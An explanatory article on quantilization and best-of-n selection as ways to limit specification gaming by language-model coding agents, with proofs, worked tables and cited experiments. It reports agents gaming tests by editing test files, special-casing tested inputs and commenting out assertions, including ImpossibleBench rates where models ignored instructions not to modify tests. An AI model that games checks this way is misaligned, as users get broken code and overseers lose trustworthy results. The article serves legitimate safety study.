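# Quantilization and best-of-n selection for language-model agents

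## Agents, scores and choosing among samples

Quantilization and best-of-n selection are two methods for using a score to choose one action out of many. Best-of-n draws n candidate actions and takes the one that scores highest. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designer already trusts and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of it, so an action's chance of being chosen depends on its probability under that distribution as well as its score. In both methods, the score is only a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, and some actions score highly by exploiting the difference. This problem arises in practice for language-model agents, which carry out software engineering and other long computer tasks by drawing their actions from a language model. Some of these agents draw several actions, or make several complete attempts, and keep one.

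### The agent loop

A language model receives a text and returns a continuation of it. To act, it needs a harness, which *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines as the non-learned code around the model. The agent is the model operating inside that code. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (typically a shell for running commands and an editor for files) and the task. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the history as an observation, and sends the updated history back to the model for the next response. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

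*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, and its main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, not its closing message. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes a similar point with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

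Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply. Research on selection uses it for a single pass through the loop, which consists of one response and its execution. This narrower sense is more useful for choosing among actions.

The harness determines which files the model can change and which commands need a user's approval. It also determines how many responses the model produces at each turn and which of them take effect.

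### Why one prompt yields many actions

Given a history, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The serving software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Two responses to the same prompt therefore usually differ, and in an agent the difference grows because each action changes the history on which the next action is based. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues in which repeated runs of a coding agent diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

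Setting the temperature to zero, where the software should always choose the likeliest token, does not remove the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that the share of tasks solved still varied between repetitions under identical settings, and in some configurations varied more at temperature zero than at 0.6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to nondeterminism in the infrastructure.

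An action is thus one draw from a distribution, and a harness can draw more than once. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this at every turn. One model proposes four or eight actions. A second model receives the task, the history and the list of proposals, and returns the number of the action it picks as most likely to make genuine progress. The harness executes that action and discards the others. Other systems let several complete runs finish and choose among the results. A candidate is any one of the samples a system chooses among, whether it is an action, a plan or a run. The proposal distribution is the distribution the candidates come from.

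### Outcome, score, selector and grader

Suppose a software repository contains a function that counts the days between two dates. The function miscounts when a leap year falls between them, and two tests fail. A user tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass, and the agent can edit every file in the repository, including the tests.

The intended outcome is a function that counts correctly for any two dates. The score is the number of tests that pass in the agent's working copy. If the harness draws several candidates, a selector picks one, either by score or by comparing the candidates directly. The final grader is whatever judges the finished work, such as a clean copy of the original tests plus tests the agent never saw. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a similar gap between intent and grading, where the evaluator may want an issue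 fixed but the grading function checks only that the code passes the unit tests.

The agent can get a perfect score in the working copy in three ways. It can repair the function, special-case the tests by adding lines that return the expected numbers for the tested dates, or edit the tests to match the wrong numbers the function already returns. A grader that restores the original tests detects the edited tests but still passes the special-cased function. Detecting the special-casing requires testing the function on unseen dates.

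The selector and the grader can also be separate, so a candidate that misleads one need not mislead the other. In the system of Bhandari and colleagues, the selector judges proposed commands by reading them, without running any tests. A separate verifier inspects the final state once, at the end, and scores it one or zero.

Gaming is doing well on the score or the grader in a way the designer did not intend. The idea is older than coding agents. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on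 an evaluation function. Neither condition depends on motive, so an agent that edits a test because it has misread the task is gaming just as much as one whose written reasoning sets out a plan to fool the grader.

The gaming rate, the share of candidates or runs that involve gaming, depends heavily on what the investigator counts. CAISI searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that GPT-5, Opus 4 and three other models had each edited test files on at least one task. None of these edits succeeded, because the scoring system restores the test files before grading, so they gamed the visible score but not the grader. Counting only successes, Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.2% of CAISI's logs on that benchmark contain solutions that passed by gaming the grader, for example by commenting out an assertion.

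Far higher figures come from tasks with no honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, gave agents full access to the test files and told them not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore proves gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks in which a single expected value had been changed. The methods match the running example. On tasks with openly contradictory tests, the Claude models gamed mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 mixed editing with special-casing and two subtler tricks. The 76% is for one 2025 model on tasks where repair was impossible, so it is not a rate for everyday work. The CAISI figure has the opposite weakness, since most of its tasks had an honest solution and its search could miss cases.

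### Three things called "the base"

Writers on selection often call the source of the candidates the "base model" or "base policy". These terms are ambiguous, which matters a great deal for quantilizers because their guarantee depends on the starting distribution being safe on average.

Strictly speaking, a base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its outputs resemble what people write. Developers then usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. As Gui explains, the reward for coding models is mostly for passing a test suite, so training reinforces any behaviour that makes the tests pass, whether or not it repairs the code.

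Adding a task prompt to either model changes the distribution again, sometimes by a surprising amount. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose instruction with a strict one that told the model to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5's gaming rate on one set of impossible programming problems fell from 92% to 1%, with no change to its weights. Under the strict prompt, o3's rate was still 33%.

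Harnesses normally sample from a model trained further by reinforcement learning, given a task prompt and a growing history. *SpecBench* (2026) lists the main commercial harnesses as Codex CLI, which runs OpenAI's models; Claude Code, which runs Anthropic's; and Gemini CLI, which runs Google's. These are all frontier models, and none is merely pretrained. One of the two proposing models that Bhandari and colleagues used is Qwen3.6-35B, which its maker released for agentic coding, although they call the proposing model the "base model".

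Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters for gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair had received reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair the second model gamed more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the first models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks for gaming to be possible. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had also already been trained on reasoning written by other models, so that comparison doesn't start from pretraining. In Gui's study, nearly every model tried to find the official fix instead of deriving one, mostly on the hardest tasks, although the environment was built so that no fix could leak. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in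 leaky training environments, which is reasonable, but the study has no before-and-after comparison to confirm it.

### Measuring how far selection moves a distribution

Selection changes how likely each candidate is. The probability ratio measures the change for a single candidate: its probability after selection divided by its probability before. Write P(a) for the probability of action a under the proposal distribution and S(a) for its probability once the selector has done its work. Then

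r(a) = S(a) / P(a).

A ratio of 1 means that selection didn't change the action's probability, and a ratio of 4 means that it made the action four times as likely.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) sums up the change over the whole distribution. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, where the average runs over actions as they occur after selection:

KL = Σ S(a) ln r(a).

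With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when selection changes nothing and positive otherwise.

This example uses invented probabilities for four actions that the agent might propose for the date function. The score rewards passing tests and gives a little credit for short changes. Editing an expected number in a test is the shortest change, special-casing takes a few lines, and a proper repair takes more. A selector that favours high scores might then shift the probabilities as follows.

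| Action | Before selection | After selection | Probability ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair, a test still fails | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | −0.183 |
| Correct repair | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.188 |
| Special-casing the tested dates | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.111 |
| Editing the tests | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.111 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.227 |

The last column is each action's probability after selection times the logarithm of its ratio to the probability before selection. For editing the tests, this is 0.08 × ln 4 = 0.111. Selection raised the rate of correct repairs from 40% to 56%, so anyone who looked only at that rate would approve of the selector. But it also raised the gaming rate from 10% to 24%. The gaming rate could not have exceeded 40%, because the gaming actions had a combined probability of 10% before selection and no action became more than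 four times as likely.

The largest ratio can rise while the KL divergence falls. If another selector raises the probability of editing the tests from 0.02 to 0.10 and shrinks the probabilities of the other three actions in proportion, the largest ratio is 5, higher than before. But the divergence is only 0.084 nats, just over a third of the total in the table. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small when one rare action becomes much more likely, and that action may be the one a designer fears. At the extreme, a selector that always chose the edited tests would have a ratio of 50 for that action and a divergence of ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

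Selection does not create actions in any of these cases. A candidate with zero probability before selection has zero probability after it, and if every candidate is gamed, any selector must choose a gamed one. Mild selection, which keeps all the ratios close to 1, must therefore leave the gaming rate close to the rate among the proposals. The 10% starting rate in the table was an assumption. The rate could be much higher for a model that has learned to pass tests and that runs them, revises its work and runs them again before it submits even one candidate. Such a model has already searched for a high score before the selector chooses, so the agent may still game often even if the selector follows a flawed score only a little.

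## The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule that limits how much more likely it can make any action. *Quantilization*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates her first post on the rule to September 2015. A paper followed at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

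She wanted an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, the standard idealized agent, which takes whichever action has the highest expected score. Told to win money on the stock market, such an agent would do so regardless of whether it caused a crash. An older alternative is satisficing, or accepting any action that is good enough. But a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a maximizer to do the task. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that can avoid this problem, provided the trusted distribution gives a low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer.

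### Definition

A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution over actions, a score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by score and works down from the top until the actions it has passed have a combined trusted probability of q. It then draws one action from this group, in proportion to the trusted probabilities. Write T(a) for the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Then

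Q(a) = T(a) / q for actions above the cut-off, and Q(a) = 0 for actions below it.

If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, that action receives whatever is needed to bring the total to 1.

The fraction q is a share of the probability, not of the number of actions. A million bizarre plans with a combined trusted probability of one in a billion take up only a billionth of the ranking, however well they score. On each draw, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have at most a one in a hundred million chance of choosing any of them.

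To apply the rule to the date-function example, suppose the designer trusts the four probabilities given earlier. The score ranks editing the tests first, then special-casing, then the correct repair, and the incomplete repair last.

| Action | Trusted probability | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Special-casing the tested dates | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
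| Correct repair | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Incomplete repair | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer drops the incomplete repairs and doubles the probability of everything else, which gives 80% correct repairs and a gaming rate of 20%. Lowering q further raises the gaming rate in this example. Gaming scores best and makes up a tenth of the trusted distribution, so at q = 0.1 the quantilizer always selects it.

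At q = 1 the rule reproduces the trusted distribution, which amounts to imitation. As q approaches zero, it settles on the highest-scoring action that has any trusted probability. Taylor suggested basing the distribution on human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to perform it. MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. That plan might score highly if the scoring is flawed, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it because people hardly ever propose it.

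### Why the expected cost has a limit

Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes but the score leaves out. The designer doesn't need to know what c is or which actions cause this harm. The proof requires only that c is never negative.

The first step is the ratio cap. Above the cut-off, Q(a) equals T(a)/q. Below it, Q(a) is zero. The action at the cut-off receives only the remainder, which cannot exceed T(a)/q. So for every action,

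Q(a) ≤ T(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is not negative. Summing over all actions then gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from the trusted distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

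If 2 of 1,000 equally likely plans are harmful, a random draw causes harm 0.2% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the 100 highest-scoring plans. At worst, both harmful plans are among them and the chance of harm is 2%. A maximizer would be certain to cause harm if a harmful plan scored highest. The protection weakens as q falls. At q = 0.01 the limit is 20%, and at q = 0.002 it is 100%, because the quantilizer draws from only two plans and both could be harmful.

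The limit is relative to the starting distribution, so it is worthless if that distribution is bad. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose a harmful plan every time without violating the inequality. The limit also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the effects of many choices add up.

### Choosing q

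A smaller q gives a higher expected score but allows a larger expected cost. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus a hidden cost, and that this cost averages at most k under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected score minus k/q.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k = 0.02. The average score in the top fraction q is then 1 − q/2.

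| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

The best guarantee is at q = 0.2. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the score by less than 0.1 and multiplies the possible harm by 20. If k were 0.5 or more in this example, no q below 1 would be worth using, and the designer should simply imitate the trusted distribution. The same holds for any k above zero when all actions score about the same, since selection then adds risk without adding value. In practice, k is hard to determine because it measures what the designer has failed to write down, so the designer has to estimate it from how the trusted distribution has performed.

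### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among rules that offer the same protection, meaning that for every possible hidden cost, the rule's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's. Any such rule must respect the ratio cap. If it made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, and only that action had a hidden cost, the rule's expected cost would exceed that limit.

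The quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible under the cap. It gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule under the same cap moves some of this probability to actions that score lower or tie, so its expected score is lower unless it only moves probability between tied actions.

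The result concerns the worst case, in which the designer knows nothing about where the hidden cost lies. A designer who knows more can do better. In the date-function example, discarding the top tenth of the ranking and choosing from the next 40% would produce a correct repair every time, but only someone who already knew that the gaming was at the top would choose that rule.

### Why the choice has to be random

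A rule that always takes the same action gives that action a probability of 1, so the action's probability ratio is 1/T(a). If the action is one plan among 1,000 equally likely ones, the ratio is 1,000, even if the plan is ordinary. The trusted distribution's good average record is then little evidence that the plan is harmless, because a single plan could be terrible without affecting the average much.

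As a compromise between imitation and maximizing the score, a designer could add the score to a measure of how closely an action resembles the demonstrations, such as the logarithm of its trusted probability, and choose the action with the highest weighted sum. This penalizes strange actions but still selects a single action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that when actions form a continuum, each single action has a probability of zero and the possible loss has no limit. To Carey's knowledge, all the published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning at the time used some form of weighted sum. They were not designed to cope with errors in the reward, and Carey argues that using them for that purpose could cause arbitrarily severe losses.

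Adding randomness can improve the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who supplies a slow one on purpose. Randomizing the choice would achieve nothing if errors in the score were scattered at random. But a maximizer picks whatever scores highest, including options whose scores are too high by mistake, so it encounters errors as reliably as if an opponent had planted them.

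Randomizing doesn't help if the agent draws from the wrong distribution. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many available actions. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a faulty state where the agent observes a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. Two common methods, softmax and ε-greedy, randomize over actions, so they nearly always lead the agent to the faulty state. An agent that instead draws at random between the two states reaches the honest one half the time.

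### When the score can err in both directions

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score errs only by overestimating an action's true value. Carey's robust reward problem relaxes this assumption. The true value of an action is U(a) + I(a), where U is the score and I is a hidden part that may be positive or negative. A distribution of demonstrations serves as the trusted distribution, and the average of I over it must be at least −k. This condition reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must demonstrate it properly. The aim is to find the rule with the highest guaranteed true value across every I that meets the condition, and the best rule depends on the limits on I.

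| Limits on the hidden part | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilization | Average score of the top fraction − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Optimization or imitation, whichever is higher | Highest score − c, or average trusted score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Average trusted score − k |

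In the first case true value can fall far below the score but exceed it only by a bounded amount. Setting c to zero gives Taylor's original result. A positive c weakens the guarantee, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer can select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Suppose that a tenth of the trusted actions each carry a hidden loss of 9 and the rest a hidden gain of 1. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe. If the losing tenth also scores best, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from that tenth and loses 9 every time. MIRI mentions a related weakness that Taylor identified: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

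Quantilization is the wrong choice when losses are bounded by some c but gains are unbounded. A quantilizer with a small q never chooses low-scoring actions. In the worst case, some of those actions have large hidden gains that keep the average loss over the demonstrations within its limit k, while every action the quantilizer does choose loses the full c. An optimizer also loses at most c, and it gets a higher score. When c is large, imitation does better than optimization because its average loss is at most k.

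If errors can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee in theory. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, and a rule chooses the first 60% of the time. If the first action has a hidden loss of a million and the second a hidden gain of a million, these would cancel out on average for people, but following the rule would lose 200,000 on average. That loss grows without limit as both amounts increase.

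The first case describes the date function fairly well. Tests may undervalue a good patch, for instance when a test is wrong, but a patch cannot be worth more than a correct function. The possible losses are much larger, since an agent with a shell can delete files or break other code. Work with wide and lasting consequences is harder to classify. Its hidden benefits may be as large as its hidden harms, in which case the guarantee no longer holds, even if the demonstrators are careful.

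### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, giving the learning system a score that differed from the true objective. In Mountain Car, the true objective was to get a car from a valley to the finish line as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a walking task, the true objective combined distance travelled with time before the episode ended, but the score was the average forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score, and the true objective subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between the upper-right bumpers, where a player can collect points indefinitely by nudging the table.

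Human players supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. In each task, Carey ranked complete demonstrations by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent optimized the score.

All three optimizers scored highly but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true results than the optimizer in every task.

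The quantilizers did less well against imitation than against optimization. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper, though it outperformed optimization in all three.

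These results also don't match the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden part has an upper limit, yet the clear success came in Hopper. Quantilization worked there because people whose hopper leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the best-scoring demonstrations were better ones. It is best suited to cases like this, where the score is a good guide within the range of human play but a bad one outside it.

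Video Pinball is a weaker test of the theorem than it appears, because the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited sample of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, scores rose as q decreased, as expected. In Video Pinball they showed no clear trend, so the networks may not have reproduced the better play they were trained on. The small sample was probably part of the problem, since the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games, compared with about 38 demonstrations in Hopper.

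### A version for corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent that learns from rewards, some of which are wrong. For example, a cleaning robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. The trusted distribution is implicitly the uniform distribution over states, and the assumption that few states have wrong rewards replaces the assumption that human actions are safe on average.

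Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that high rewards are common. At least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. Suppose that one of 1,000 states is faulty. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 32 states reach it. At most one of them is faulty, so the agent has at least about a 97% chance of settling in a state whose true reward is at least 0.968. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.94. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learner's average true reward can be close to 0.

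A quantilizer's true reward can depend heavily on how many good options it has, as a small experiment by Everitt and colleagues shows. They placed agents on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward below 0.01. The quantilizing agents observed about the same reward but earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect when an agent that draws the faulty tile stays on it.

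In most tasks, an agent can't collect rewards by standing still, so it has to choose between policies, which are complete ways of behaving. Everitt and colleagues warn against drawing at random from the high-scoring policies. If many routes lead to a single faulty state, most of these policies may get their reward from it, and the draw only varies the route. Their general version therefore requires the policies in the draw to get their rewards from separate sets of states. They describe it as a theoretical construction unsuitable for practical use, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy before choosing one.

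## Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Quantilizing requires knowing where an action ranks within the whole trusted distribution. The harness of a language-model agent can't rank every response the model might give, but it can draw a few responses and score them, which is all that best-of-n requires. Best-of-n also makes any response at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw from the model, so best-of-10 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

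### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

A candidate's score quantile u is the share of the proposal distribution that scores no higher than it does. A candidate at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model would propose. If no two candidates tie, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws falls below a given quantile u only if all n draws fall below it. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability u^n. The derivative of u^n is the density of the selected candidate's quantile. A single draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so the same expression is also the probability ratio:

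r(u) = n u^(n−1).

For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top of the ranking, 3.9 at u = 0.9 and 0.02 at the median. It passes 1 at about u = 0.77, so selection makes the lowest 77% of proposals less likely and the rest more likely.

The ratio never exceeds n, so S(a) ≤ n P(a) for every candidate. By the same steps as in the quantilizer's proof, the hidden cost c(a) then satisfies

Σ S(a) c(a) ≤ n Σ P(a) c(a).

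The expected hidden cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of a single draw from the proposal distribution. This is the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q and the proposal distribution in place of the trusted one.

The date-function example has only four actions, so two draws can easily be the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probabilities for such cases. If F is the chance that a draw scores no higher than action a, and G is the chance that it scores lower, best-of-n selects a with probability F^n − G^n. The results below use the same ranking as before, in which editing the tests scores best.

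| Action | Proposal probability | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 0.183 |
| Special-casing the tested dates | 0.08 | 0.150 | 0.266 | 0.468 |
| Correct repair | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Incomplete repair | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

The gaming rate rises from 10% to 19%, 34% and 65% at n = 2, 4 and 10. Quantilizers with the same caps have gaming rates of 20%, 40% and 100%. Best-of-n has lower rates because it reaches its cap only at the very top of the ranking, while a quantilizer applies the full ratio to everything above its cut-off. For the same reason, best-of-n is worse at discarding poor work. At n = 2, a quarter of its choices are incomplete repairs, and it selects a correct repair 56% of the time, compared with 80% for the quantilizer.

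The share of correct repairs peaks at about 60% when n = 3 and falls as n increases further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a general condition for such a turning point by treating n as continuous. To use the condition, a designer would need to know the true reward at each score quantile, and could then use that information to select outputs directly.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

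For best-of-n without ties, averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected candidates gives

KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The logarithm splits into ln n and (n − 1) ln u. The first part is constant, so its average is ln n. For the second part, integration by parts shows that the average of ln u under the density n u^(n−1) is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

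The divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. It grows with the logarithm of n, while the ratio cap grows in proportion to n.

Several earlier papers used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n picks the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so neither output can become more than twice as likely, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. At n = 10, the true divergence is 0.685 and the formula gives 1.40. At n = 100, the true divergence is 0.693 and the formula gives 3.62.

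The formula is exact only when ties never happen, and drawing the same output twice counts as a tie. An output that takes up a range of quantiles has a single probability ratio, the average of n u^(n−1) over that range. This averaging removes some of the variation that the integral counts, so the true divergence is lower than the formula gives. The error is small when every output is rare. It is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. For best-of-10 with no output more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0002 nats.

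A long patch probably meets this condition, because a model seldom writes exactly the same one twice, but a single command from an agent may not meet it. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their tighter bound at about n = 20.

Risk can keep growing after the divergence has levelled off. In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. By n = 20, best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. Going from n = 20 to n = 100 raises the divergence only from 1.37 to 1.41 nats, but it makes the rare output, which could be an exploit, five times as likely, from 0.2% to 1%.

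Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to cases where several outputs have the same score, provided selection leaves the relative probabilities of the tied outputs unchanged. He also derived bounds for other measures of the distance between two distributions, in each case by replacing the logarithm in the integral with another function of n u^(n−1).

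| Divergence | What it measures | Upper bound for best-of-n | Value at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Average log ratio after selection | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 1.40 |
| Forward KL | Average log of the inverse ratio before selection | n − 1 − ln n | 6.70 |
| Chi-squared | Average squared distance of the ratio from 1, before selection | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 4.26 |
| Total variation | Largest change in the probability of any set of outputs | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.70 |
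| Rényi, order α | A log average that gives more weight to large ratios as α rises | ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1) | 1.66 for α = 2 |

The Rényi family connects KL divergence with the ratio cap. The bound becomes the KL formula as α approaches 1, and it approaches ln n, the logarithm of the cap, as α goes to infinity. Limiting the KL divergence controls a typical ratio rather than the largest one, which the cap controls.

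Mroueh also uses the divergence to bound the gain in score. If the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ√(2 KL). This bound is 1.67σ for best-of-10 and 2.69σ for best-of-100. For normally distributed scores, the gains are 1.54σ and 2.51σ. Going from 10 to 100 candidates therefore raises the gain by about 60%, while the possible hidden cost rises tenfold.

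A designer who can bound the score's errors gets a stronger guarantee. If the score is always within ε of the true value, the gain in score and the gain in true value differ by at most 2ε times the total variation. This limit is about 1.4ε for best-of-10 and below 2ε for any n. But many cases of gaming violate this assumption. For example, a worthless patch can pass every test in a test suite.

### Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer

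The average score quantile after best-of-n is n/(n + 1). Among n candidates and one fresh draw, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best candidate beats the fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper limit when ties are possible, counting a tie as half a win. A quantilizer's average score quantile is 1 − q/2, the middle of its top fraction q. Its KL divergence is ln(1/q), because every action it can choose is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution.

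| Rule | Ratio cap | KL (nats) | Average score quantile | Candidates drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10 |
| Random choice from the top 5 of 50 | 10 | 1.90 | 0.941 | 50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10 on average, with a known cut-off |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.877 | 4 on average, with a known cut-off |

At a cap of 10, the quantilizer scores higher than best-of-10, as Taylor's optimality proof implies. But at a divergence of 1.40 nats, best-of-10 scores higher than the quantilizer with q of about 0.25. Best-of-10 achieves an average quantile of 0.9091, very close to 0.9095, the maximum for any rule with that divergence. A rule that weights each candidate by an exponential function of its quantile reaches that maximum.

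Best-of-n therefore raises the score efficiently if the aim is to limit KL divergence, but less efficiently if the aim is to limit the worst hidden cost. In the earlier example, with evenly spread scores and an average hidden cost of at most 0.02, best-of-n guarantees a true value of n/(n + 1) − 0.02n. This is highest at n = 6, where it is 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the best quantilizer.

A harness can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing a larger batch of m candidates and choosing at random among the top k. A particular draw is eligible only if fewer than k of the other m − 1 score higher, and it then has a 1/k chance of selection. Since any of the m draws could produce a given candidate, its probability ratio is m/k times the probability that it is eligible. The ratio is therefore at most m/k, which is 10 for the top 5 of 50. Best-of-10 is the same rule with k = 1 and m = 10. As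 m grows with k/m fixed, the cut-off becomes more accurate and the rule approaches an exact quantilizer.

Raising the average quantile from 0.909 to 0.941 in this way takes five times as many candidates. That may be practical for short proposals at a single turn, but it takes a lot of compute when each candidate is a complete run with hundreds of tool calls.

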